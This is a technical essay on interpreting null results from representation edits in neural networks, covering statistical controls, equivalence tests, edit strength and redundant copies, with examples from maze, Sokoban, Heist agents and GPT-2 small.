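The two conditions differ by 29 percentage points at the decision squares, but by only 0.38 points in the first row. A researcher who looked only at the first row might conclude that the channels barely matter.

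Most of the discrepancy probably comes from averaging over squares where the cheese's location makes no difference. In a maze without loops, the first step towards the old location differs from the first step towards the new one only on the path between them, so even a mouse that cared only about cheese would take the same step everywhere else. This mouse also often heads for the corner wherever the cheese is.

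An invented example shows how strong the dilution can be. Suppose a maze has 100 free squares, and either kind of replacement shifts the probabilities by 0.7 points at 99 of them. At the last square, a fork, the shift is 60 points when the cheese is elsewhere and 5 points when it is in the same place. The averages are then 1.29 and 0.74 points, so a 55-point gap at the fork shrinks to about half a point in the averages. Mini and colleagues raised this possibility, noting that their statistic does not distinguish many tiny changes from large shifts at "a few central squares". Their averages alone can't confirm that this happened, because they combine forks with corridors.

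The measures also differ in what they count. Mini and colleagues describe the first one as both an average absolute difference and the total-variation distance, but these differ. If 60 points of probability move from left to right, the total-variation distance is 60 points, but the average absolute difference over five actions is 24. Counting changes in the most likely action can instead overstate the effect, since a shift from 51% to 49% counts as much as one from 99% to 1%. The 40% also includes every change of action, whether or not the mouse turned towards the encoded cheese.

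### Why the baseline is the same-value control

In the same-value condition, the most likely action changed at 11% of forks even though the cheese's location did not, so zero is the wrong baseline. The inserted activations came from a maze with different walls, so they may have carried other information or fitted badly with the rest of the network. The effect of the location itself is closer to 40% − 11% = 29 percentage points. If each maze supplied one case and the two conditions were separate samples, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points either way.

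The averages support the same reading. The cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was elsewhere, while the other channels did not. But even when the cheese was in the same place, the cheese-tracking channels had more effect than the others (0.88% against 0.60%). Mini and colleagues conclude that these channels probably influence behaviour weakly through something besides the cheese's location, though the researchers may also have happened to select channels with a large influence of any kind.

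A null effect means that an edit to a new value changes the action no more often than an edit to the same value. If both changed the action at 11% of forks, the result would be null even though the mouse often behaved differently. Eftekharizadeh shows that the raw effect can be misleading. In the strongest case, an edit that seemed to act on the hint had a clear effect, but an edit along a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it.

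### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose an experimenter tries an edit at 20 forks and the same-value control at 20 others. The action changes at 6 forks with the edit and at 3 with the control. The difference of 15 percentage points is not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +40 points, so the results are compatible with no effect and also with an effect larger than the one Mini and colleagues found.

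Researchers outside AI also commonly mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. A statistical test can show that an effect is smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide how large an effect would matter.

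Statisticians call this the smallest effect size of interest. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain begin to feel "slightly better" when their pain falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. For a representation edit, the world-change control can help set the threshold. If moving the real cheese changes the mouse's turn at 60% of forks, a perfect edit should change it about as often. The experimenter might decide in advance that an effect below 10 percentage points, a sixth of that, is too small to matter for the question about the goal.

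When neither theory nor practical consequences supply a limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. This is a poor basis for a claim about goals, because a small experiment would get a wide limit, and an effect of 30 points could count as negligible.

An equivalence test then checks whether the effect lies within the chosen limits. It consists of two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is −10 points or lower and the other of the hypothesis that it is +10 points or higher. If the experimenter can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can conclude that the effect is smaller than 10 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −10 and +10.

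Suppose the action changes at 12% of forks with the edit and 10% with the control. With 50 forks in each condition, the 90% interval for the difference is about −8 to +12 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 forks in each, it is about −2 to +6 points, and the experimenter can rule out an effect of 10 points. With 10,000 in each, the 2-point difference would be statistically significant but still too small to matter.

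Ferrara used an equivalence test on models' yes-or-no reports about their own activations. Over 11,216 paired trials, he ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points on his detection score. As a positive control, he trained a model to notice changes to its activations, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. However, the equivalence result applies only to the yes-or-no reports. The confidence scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct contained a signal that those reports did not, so even a tight limit on one measure does not rule out an effect on another.

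A positive control's effect should also not be too easy to detect. If moving the real cheese changes the mouse's choice almost every time, detecting that change shows only that the procedure can detect large effects. A better control is an intervention that changes the action about as often as the smallest effect of interest would.

### No changes in n trials

Sometimes an edit never changes the action at all. The usual formula for a margin of error then gives zero, which is clearly wrong after, say, ten trials. But the upper limit is easy to work out. If the edit changes the action with probability p, the chance of seeing no change in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

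(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, 60 trials without a change would happen less than 5% of the time. The bound is 26% for 10 trials, 14% for 20 and 1% for 300. When n is large, 3/n is a good approximation. In Arghal and colleagues' grid world, where 0 of 456 trials showed a change, the bound would be 0.65% if the trials were independent.

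The bound applies only to situations like the ones the experimenter sampled. A bound from sixty mazes with cheese far from the corner does not apply to mazes with cheese near the corner. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar point about patching scores in general, which are averages over a particular population of tests. A low bound also does not show that the edit wrote the intended location into the network.

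### Trials that are not independent

The formula is valid only if each trial provides new information, and repeated runs in the same maze often don't. The maze network always gives the same probabilities for the same picture and the same edit, so checking the most likely action 60 times at one fork provides no more information than checking it once.

If the agent samples its actions at random, repeating a run helps estimate the action probabilities in that maze, but it doesn't show what would happen in other mazes. Suppose 60 runs consist of ten in each of six mazes, and the action never changes. Treating them as 60 independent trials gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the rate of change. If runs within a maze always agree, there are really only six trials, and the bound is 39%. The truth may lie in between, but 60 identical results contain no information about how much runs within a maze tend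 to agree, so the cautious choice is to use the number of mazes as the sample size.

The same applies to several squares in one maze, or several layers patched for one pair of mazes. When there are some changes to analyse, an experimenter can average the results within each maze before comparing mazes, or calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole mazes.

In language models, prompts that share a template can be related in the same way. Wu and colleagues identified the important connections in GPT-2 small for 1,000 sentences that tested whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. The sentences fell into two groups of templates, and the connections that mattered for one group barely overlapped with those that mattered for the other. A test using a thousand prompts from a single template could therefore give a very precise result for one set of connections and miss another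 completely.

### Opposite effects that cancel

An edit's average effect can be zero because the edit does nothing, or because its effects in different situations cancel out. Suppose an experimenter moves the encoded cheese from right to left in half of the mazes and from left to right in the other half, and the edit works well. The probability of turning left rises by 30 percentage points in the first half and falls by 30 in the second, so the average change is zero.

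Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation and gives an average of 30 points. But absolute values can't be negative, so random variation alone makes their average positive, and the experimenter has to compare that average with the same-value control. It is usually better to count changes towards the newly encoded location as positive and changes away from it as negative. In this example, every maze then contributes +30 points.

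Even with this scoring, an edit's effects in different mazes can cancel out in the average, for instance if the edit attracts the mouse to encoded cheese near the corner and repels it from encoded cheese far away. Plotting the result for each maze would reveal this, but an equivalence test on the average would not, however many mazes the experimenter used.

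## Checking that the edit was strong enough and encoded the right content

Suppose the mouse turns when the real cheese moves, but an equivalence test has ruled out any sizeable effect of editing the cheese's encoded location. The edit itself may still be at fault. It makes sense to check first whether the edit site influences the action, because if it doesn't, no edit there will work.

### A path from the edit site to the action

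An edit can change an activation without affecting later layers. Many networks pass activations through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If an edit raises an activation from −0.4 to −0.1, the ReLU outputs zero either way. In the maze network, the block of layers after channel 55 starts with a ReLU, so the channel's negative values don't affect what that block computes. Mini and colleagues point out that these values could still affect the action, because the network adds the original activations back in after the block. But when they replaced all the negative values with a typical negative value, they could steer the mouse about as well as before. An edit confined to those values would therefore probably have had little effect, whatever the mouse was heading for.

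Language models contain a similar trap. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 activations and then multiplies them by a matrix W to get 768 outputs. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, the output stays exactly the same:

W(h + δ) = Wh + Wδ = Wh.

As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* notes, such changes span at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the space. A probe trained on the 3,072 activations may rely on some of those dimensions, and an edit built from it could then have little effect on the rest of the model.

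An experimenter can test the site by replacing all of its activations with those from a run in which the fact really has the new value. In the maze network, the picture affects the output only through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, so replacing all 32,768 of that layer's activations must have the same effect as moving the real cheese. The result isn't guaranteed at a smaller site, such as a single channel, so the test is worth running there.

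The right place in a network to edit can also differ between two closely related edits. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square. Probes could decode the agent's plans from these activations, including the direction from which it would next step onto a square and the direction in which it would next push a box off one. The same checks apply to editing these plans as to editing facts about the world.

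In one set of 200 levels, the agent always pushed a box onto the nearest target, which blocked a corridor leading to another box. Editing the agent's planned route at layer 2 often prevented this mistake, but editing the planned push at that layer did no better than a random edit. At layer 3, editing the planned push worked much better than editing the route. A researcher who had edited the push only at layer 2 might have concluded that the planned push didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

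### Reading the new value with a fresh probe

If the site can affect the action, the experimenter next checks whether the edit encoded the new value. Many edits use the weights of a probe as the direction of change, and that probe can't provide an independent check. If its score is w·h + b and the edit adds αw to the activations, the new score is

w·(h + αw) + b = w·h + b + α|w|².

The last term is positive for any positive α. The score therefore rises whether or not the network encodes the fact in that direction.

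A better test is a new probe, trained on different examples and not used to build the edit, preferably applied to a later layer. A new probe on the edited layer may learn almost the same weights as the old one. If the probe detects the new value in a later layer, that suggests the network carried the value forward.

The reading after the edit should also be similar to the readings that real inputs produce. Suppose the fresh probe gives scores between 2 and 5 when there is real cheese down the right-hand branch. A score of 0.3 after the edit suggests that the edit was too weak, and a score of 40 suggests that it created activations unlike any the network normally produces. Researchers can use other probes to check that the edit did not change how the network represents unrelated facts, such as the positions of the walls.

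Bush and colleagues read the agent's plans back after editing them. In some levels, the agent could take a short or a long path, and they edited the plan at the squares on the short path and at the first square of the long one. Four steps later, a probe decoded a plan to take the long path. The edit had directly changed the probe's readings only on the edited squares, so the network must have computed the rest of the new plan. Reading the plan with a separately trained probe would make this kind of evidence stronger.

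If a probe that works well on real inputs can't find the new value after the edit, there is little reason to expect the agent to act on that value, which could help explain a null effect. Finding the value is less informative, because any probe can detect information that the network doesn't use.

### A range of strengths

Suppose a mouse at a fork prefers left to right by 4 logits, and each unit of edit strength α lowers this preference by 1.5 logits. The turn flips when 4 − 1.5α = 0, or at about 2.7 units. Suppose also that the natural range is 2 units, meaning that moving real cheese from the left branch to the right never shifts the activations by more than 2 units in the direction of the edit.

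| Edit strength | Preference for left (logits) | P(left) | Most likely turn | Within the natural range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 98% | left | yes |
| 1 | 2.5 | 92% | left | yes |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% | left | yes |
| 3 | −0.5 | 38% | right | no |

An experimenter who stays within the natural range and records only the most likely turn will see no effect at any strength. But the edit has removed 3 of the 4 logits, which would be very surprising if the mouse's choice didn't depend on the encoded location. The slope of 1.5 logits per unit is therefore more informative than whether the turn flipped. If the choice didn't depend on the encoded location, the slope should be no steeper than that of a random edit.

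There are two ways to get a flip without leaving the natural range. One is to choose a fork where the mouse's preference is weaker. If it prefers left by only 1 logit, the same edit flips the turn at about 0.7 units, but a random disturbance will also flip it more easily. The other is to edit several sites at once. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* similarly argues that a component that consistently removes half of a language model's preference for an answer matters even if it never changes the answer, because three such components together would.

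In the maze network, editing several channels steered the mouse better than editing one, even when the single edit was stronger. Mini and colleagues chose the value of +5.5 for channel 55 by trying a range of strengths on one maze. They then measured how well they could steer the mouse to each square of 13×13 mazes without cheese. The average path probability, again a geometric mean over the steps, was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation to only +1.0 in each of the 11 cheese-tracking channels. A weak result from editing one channel may therefore mean that other channels still carry the old location.

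Because of ReLUs, an edit can have no effect until its strength passes some threshold, after which the effect rises steeply. A very strong edit can damage the network so badly that the agent stops behaving sensibly. Bush and colleagues found both kinds of failure in Sokoban. Their levels had a short route, which the agent took without an edit, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, to encode that the agent would not go there. They also added a vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent reached that square. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

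The edits succeeded less often when the vectors were too weak or too strong. Bush and colleagues also edited between zero and three squares on the long route. Editing more squares helped when the vectors were weak but hurt when they were strong, probably because the total disturbance became too large. Testing only one combination of strength and number of squares could therefore have missed an effect that another combination would have shown. Leaving out the "never" vectors also made the edits less successful, especially when the aim was to change the agent's own path rather than a box's.

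Trying many edit strengths makes a null result more convincing, provided that they cover the natural range, but it also makes it more likely that one strength may appear to work by chance. An experimenter can guard against such a false positive by choosing the strength on one set of mazes and testing it on another.

### A random edit of the same size

A random control edit is usually considered the same size as the edit being tested if the two have the same norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Bush and colleagues scaled vectors from randomly initialised probes to norms similar to those of vectors from trained probes. They used 200 levels for the agent's path and another 200 for a box's route, and averaged the results over five trained and five random probes.

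| Planned route edited | Layer | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better, but random edits still sent the agent down the long path in about 30% of cases. Disturbing the squares on the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. Without this control, a researcher might have taken a 30% success rate as evidence that the edit had encoded the intended plan.

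The random results also varied widely. For the agent's path at layer 3, the average over the five probes was 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points. A spread that large means at least one random probe succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. A single random edit is therefore a poor control, and it is better to compare the intended edit with the whole distribution of random ones.

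The control also helps explain a null effect. If random edits of the same size often change the action but the intended edit doesn't, the site affects the action and the edit was large enough to disturb it. The intended edit may then have encoded the wrong content, or the action may not depend on the fact. If neither kind of edit changes the action, the edits may be too small or the site may have little influence.

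This second result needs careful interpretation, because a random direction in a large network overlaps very little with any particular direction. The typical overlap between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is 18% for the 32 activations of a Sokoban square and 0.6% for the 32,768 activations in the maze network's layer. A random edit to that layer could therefore be too weak to affect the cheese's encoded location, even if an edit of the same size in the right direction would move it a long way.

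### Adding and subtracting the cheese vector

The cheese vector, the difference that cheese makes to the activations when the mouse is at its starting square, shows why an experimenter should also try an edit in both directions. Mini and colleagues applied it throughout the maze according to

edited activations = original activations + α × cheese vector,

so α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it. It was the first edit they tried on the network.

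Mini and colleagues tested both edits at the forks of 100 mazes. Subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of the action leading to the cheese, and the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed towards the top-right. Adding the vector had almost no effect. Other values of α made no appreciable difference, so a weak edit alone doesn't explain why adding the vector failed.

To test whether the subtraction was merely disrupting the network, Mini and colleagues tried adding random numbers of about the same magnitude as the cheese vector's entries instead. This made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, whereas after the subtraction it could still find its way through the maze. However, matching the magnitude of the entries doesn't guarantee that the noise had the same pattern as the vector, which may be concentrated around the cheese. A cheese vector from another maze is a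 closer match in that respect, and subtracting one had no effect when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, proposed an explanation in which the vector changes the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting the vector would remove the signal that cheese is there. Adding it would strengthen the signal but make no difference, because the network can already detect the cheese. This is called saturation, when an effect stops growing because the response has reached its limit.

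Suppose the later layers respond to a cheese signal x by computing min(x, 1), and that real cheese gives x = 1. Subtracting 1 from the signal lowers the response from 1 to 0, but adding 1 raises the signal to 2 and leaves the response at 1. The behaviour depends on the signal, yet an experimenter who only added to it would find no effect at any strength.

Grietzer's explanation predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place, even when the walls differ. Mini and colleagues found that it does. The vector also worked when the cheese was close to its original position, but according to their paper only within about two squares. So the vector seems to encode cheese at a particular location, not a general desire for cheese.

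If the explanation is right, subtracting the vector should also have the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. In some mazes the mouse behaved identically both times, but in a few it didn't. This may be because the mouse's own position affects the activations, and the vector was computed with the mouse on its starting square. Mini and colleagues treat "hides the cheese" as a good approximation rather than a complete account.

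Saturation also fits the result of editing channel 55. Setting one activation to +5.5 also strengthened a cheese signal, but it often attracted the mouse. This edit usually created a signal where there was no cheese, so the response had room to increase. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese would test the idea directly. At the starting square, the mouse is certain to act as if the cheese were present, because the activations without cheese plus the vector are exactly the activations with cheese. Its behaviour at later squares would show how well the vector works away from the start.

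Mini and colleagues also built a vector intended to attract the mouse to the top-right corner, by subtracting the activations for each original maze from those for the version with a higher reachable square. This vector had the opposite asymmetry. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. They found this surprising. Saturation may explain this result too. The original maze has no reachable square that high, so its activations may contain little of the signal that subtracting the vector was supposed to remove.

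People disagree about what such edits change. A commenter on the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, replied that he would count changing that belief as part of redirecting the motivation to seek cheese. The distinction matters for interpreting a null effect because, if the cheese vector mainly hides the cheese, a mouse that ignores cheese after the subtraction may still have the same goal as before. An experimenter who wants to know whether the goal depends on the cheese's location should describe the edit as a change to the encoded location and leave the goal to be inferred.

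Another reader suggested subtracting the vector at different layers. At the input, this deletes the cheese from the picture, so it has to work. The reader expected it to keep working in layers where the network was mainly decoding the picture, and to stop working in layers where the network had begun planning its moves. If so, the same subtraction could have a large effect at one layer and none at a later one.

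### An unexpected encoding in the Heist agent

The usual edits sometimes fail because the network encodes the information in a form the experimenter didn't expect. In the game Heist, an agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. Researchers trained a small network on this game and tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to any of the objects, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

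Ordinary steering, including with vectors like those Mini and colleagues used, redirected this agent much less effectively. The researchers then tried adding the same number to every activation in a layer. With an offset of +4.8 in one of the later convolutional layers, the agent took the green key first 94% of the time. Negative offsets led it towards the red key, which it took first in 52% of runs at the most effective offset, −5.8.

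This worked because the network uses the same channels for every object, at different levels of activation. Strongly negative activations mark parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Adding a positive number makes the activations look more like those from later in the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key and should go for the green one.

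The explanation is incomplete, since it doesn't account for the red key. In an earlier layer, an offset of only +0.30 made the agent take the red key first 75% of the time, but in the later layer, getting the agent to take the red key first required a negative offset. The researchers couldn't predict which offset would lead the agent to which object. Still, if they had stopped after ordinary steering, they might have wrongly concluded that nothing in these layers could change the agent's choice of key.

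It's less clear what the successful offset shows about how the agent normally chooses, since the researchers acknowledge that it may work through a different mechanism. They found better evidence by setting activations to zero, a value within the normal range, in every arm of the maze except one. The agent went to the remaining arm in every test. When they instead changed a channel at a single location to attract the agent there, most successful edits needed values well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

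### Effects that depend on unnatural activations

If an edit has no effect, increasing its strength until the agent's behaviour changes doesn't show that the agent normally uses the edited representation. A strong edit can produce activations that no real input would, and the network may process them in a way it never normally does.

Replacing natural values with other natural values can still produce an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle because its distance from the centre is √2, or about 1.41. The researchers also found that three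 common methods of editing real networks moved activations away from their natural distribution.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how such a combination can make an unused piece of information look important. Consider a network that receives a number x, computes three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is always x, and only the third activation contributes to it. The first carries the right information but is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but is zero for every input.

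Now suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in information from a run where it was 3. The original activations are (1, 0, 1). Patching only the first gives (3, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Patching only the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. But if the researcher patches along the direction that combines the first two equally, the activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network behaves as if the input had been 3, although the edit didn't change the third activation, the only one that normally matters. The first activation differed between the runs, and the edit transferred part of that difference to the second.

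The same thing happened in GPT-2 small when the task was to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The model normally prefers the correct name by about 3.5 logits. The researchers patched information about the order of the names to try to make the model choose the wrong one. They used optimisation to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry this information. They also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

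| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the layer as a whole didn't carry the information in a way that the model used. But patching one direction within the layer removed almost half of the preference. Most of this effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output. That part should have been irrelevant, so this suggests that the patch worked by activating a normally idle pathway. A similar test on the direction in the residual stream left most of the effect in place (127.5%). The null effect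 from the whole layer was therefore a better guide to what the layer does than the effect from one direction.

These illusions don't require an especially strong edit, since the patch in the three-activation network used only values from normal runs. It is also debatable which pathway is the "real" one. According to the paper, rotating the network's coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the genuine one, but this is less of a problem in GPT-2 small, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

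Grant and colleagues construct another example, in which a small network sorts inputs into classes A and B. They subtract the average activations for B from the average for A and add the difference to the activations for an input from B. Many steering vectors are made this way. The network then classifies the input as A, but for one of the two kinds of B input it does so only through a unit that is inactive for every real A. The effect disappears when they move the edited activations to the nearest point on the line between the two real examples of A, and they take this to confirm that it depended on unnatural activations.

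That test can produce a misleading null effect. In their example, the nearest point is halfway between the two real As, and the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A. The effect would therefore disappear even for the other kind of B input, where the edit worked through a unit that some real As also use. It is safer to compare the edited activations with individual real examples and check which units become active only after the edit.

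An edit can also look harmless in one situation and change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues add a number representing the context to their network. The edited input remains an A while this number is below 0.75, but becomes a third class, C, above that. Without the edit, the number would have to exceed 1 to produce C. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the change. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in different contexts and reporting how far the edits move activations from the natural distribution.

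They also tried to make the edits more natural by penalising edited activations that differ from real ones with the same intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the natural distribution without making the edits less accurate. The penalty reduces the risk of activating idle pathways but doesn't remove it. Some unnatural activations are harmless, such as those that differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore.

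A very strong edit can still be a useful test of the site, because if it changes the action, there must be some path from the site to the action. To judge whether the agent normally uses that path, the experimenter should look at the edit strength at which the effect begins. At the fork in the earlier example, the turn flips at 2.7 units, outside the natural range of 2, but the preference for the original turn falls steadily from the start. This suggests that the encoded location already influences the choice at natural strengths. If the logits had stayed flat up to 2 units and the turn had flipped only at 6, the flip would be poor evidence that the mouse normally uses the representation.

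## Looking for other copies that overrode the edit

Suppose an experimenter changes the cheese's encoded location from the left branch to the right one. A fresh probe finds the new location at the edit site, and the edit is as strong as the change produced by moving the real cheese. The mouse turns right when the real cheese moves to the right, but it still turns left after the edit. The network may have taken the old location from somewhere the edit didn't reach, or other components may have compensated for the edit.

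### Three mechanisms and the traces they leave

A redundant copy exists before the edit. If eleven channels carry the cheese's location and the experimenter edits only one, later layers can still use the old location from the other ten.

A model can recompute the old value after the edit. The later layers of a language model can recover it from earlier words in the prompt, and in an agent with memory, the next observation can restore it.

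Self-repair doesn't require the network to store or derive the old value, because other components simply offset the edit's effect on the action.

To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenter compares probe readings and component outputs with and without the edit, then makes another edit to test the most likely explanation.

| | Redundant copies | Recomputation | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
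| Probes after the edit | find the old value at other sites, as they did before the edit | find the new value at first, then the old one again at later layers or time steps | may go on finding the new value |
| Outputs of other components | the components that carry the other copies produce the same output as before | later components write the old value again | some components push harder for the original action, or push less against it |
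| Edit that settles it | edit all the known copies together | repeat the edit at every later layer or time step | repeat the edit while holding the other components at their outputs from the unedited run |

Probe readings alone can't show that another copy overrode the edit, because a probe can find the old value at a site that the network never uses. Holding components at their earlier outputs can also block the edit itself, if one of those components normally passes the cheese's location on to the action. The test is therefore inconclusive if the action doesn't change, but a change of action is good evidence of self-repair.

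### A network with three copies

In a hypothetical network with three copies of the cheese's location, each copy adds +1 to the preference for turning left if it encodes cheese on the left, and −1 if it encodes cheese on the right. The sum, called the margin, is the logit difference between left and right. With cheese on the left, the margin is 3, so the probability of turning left is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

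We can now add a repair component that outputs zero in the unedited run. When the margin falls, it adds back the lost amount, up to 2.

| Copies edited | Margin, no repair | P(left), no repair | Margin, with repair | P(left), with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 3 | −3 | 5% | −1 | 27% |

Without repair, editing one copy leaves the most likely action unchanged but reduces the margin by 2, which an experimenter can detect by measuring it. Editing two copies changes the action. With repair, editing one copy changes neither the probability nor the margin, so no behavioural measure will detect the edit. The only trace is inside the network, where the repair component's output rises from 0 to 2.

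The toy network also suggests a way to check for missing copies. Moving the real cheese changes all three copies and, without repair, shifts the margin from 3 to −3. Editing one copy produces a third of that shift, and editing two produces two thirds. An experimenter who knows of only two copies can therefore see that a third of the shift is unexplained and that there is reason to keep looking.

### Single and joint edits

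The interaction between two edits is the effect of making them together minus the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = effect(1 and 2) − effect(1) − effect(2).

In the toy network without repair, editing both sites changes the margin by 4 and editing either site alone changes it by 2, so the interaction is zero. With repair, editing both sites changes the margin by 2 and editing either alone doesn't change it, so the interaction is 2. A positive interaction in the logits means that the network compensated for at least part of one edit while the other site was intact.

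The same calculation can mislead when done with probabilities, because the curve that converts logits into probabilities can make copies appear to interact when their effects on the logits simply add up. Without repair, each single edit lowers the probability of turning left by 22 percentage points and the joint edit lowers it by 68, which is 24 points more than the two single edits combined.

A positive interaction can also occur without self-repair. Suppose the later layers turn the mouse left if any copy encodes cheese on the left. Editing one of two copies then leaves the turn unchanged and editing both changes it, although no component has changed its output to compensate. To distinguish this from self-repair, the experimenter needs to look at component outputs as well as behaviour.

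GPT-2 small has a strong interaction of this kind when choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three attention heads that normally supply the name, together with their eight known backups, did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each head individually.

Testing every combination is rarely possible, because n sites form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − 1 sets in all. The maze network's 11 cheese-tracking channels form 55 pairs and 2,047 sets. All 128 channels in the layer form 8,128 pairs, 341,376 triples and a 39-digit number of sets.

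The experimenter also cannot safely narrow the search by testing each site alone and discarding those with no effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact network, with the same activation and the same (zero) effect when removed. The paper therefore measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact network and once with the main components already removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. This takes two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, or 284 for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, compared with 487,344 possible sets of three heads.

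The ranking put a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best ranking based on the intact network did so 67% of the time. The researchers also tested 16 other sets of three heads whose removal hurt the model's performance by a similar amount, and removing these sets identified the backups no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* similarly finds that compensation in a vision model depends on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

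The same procedure could work for a representation edit. The experimenter would leave the original edit in place, edit each other site in turn, and look for sites whose effect is larger than it was without the original edit. This might miss the other copies if there are three in total and any one is enough to turn the mouse left, because editing a second copy would still change nothing. Editing candidates in groups helps, but a group edit also disturbs the network more, so it needs a random control of the same total size and a same-value control at the same sites.

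### Restoring the old value instead of removing it

Some copies are easier to find with the experiment reversed. Normally, the experimenter starts with a run where the cheese is on the left and replaces one copy of its location. In reverse, the cheese is on the right, and the experimenter sets one copy back to the left to see whether the mouse turns left. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method noising and the second denoising, and warn that they can give very different results.

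They explain the difference with two simple circuits. In an OR circuit, either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing the right value from one has no effect because the other still has it, but restoring it in either one brings the behaviour back, so only restoring reveals the components. In an AND circuit, the behaviour needs both components, so only removing reveals them. If the network simply adds the copies up, as in the toy example, restoring one copy raises the margin from −3 to −1, the same amount that removing one lowers it, and the experimenter learns nothing new from the reversed experiment.

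Restoring a value shows that it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, given everything else in that run, but not that it is necessary. A component late in the network may only pass on what earlier ones computed, so restoring its output can bring the behaviour back even if the important computation happened earlier.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest treating backup heads as OR circuits. The analogy fits copies that are always active, but it fits less well when a backup is dormant in the original run. The experimenter restores a component by inserting its output from that run, and a dormant backup's output contains little to restore. Restoring can therefore reveal the main component, which looked unimportant when it was removed, but finding the backup still requires removing the main component first.

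### Backup causes

Philosophers have long discussed the same problem under the name preemption. A simple theory of causation holds that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose a gardener waters a plant, and a neighbour would have watered it if the gardener had forgotten. The plant would have survived either way, so by this test the gardener's watering didn't keep it alive, although it plainly did. In preemption only one cause is active, whereas in Yetman's example a grease fire and a lightning strike both set a house alight.

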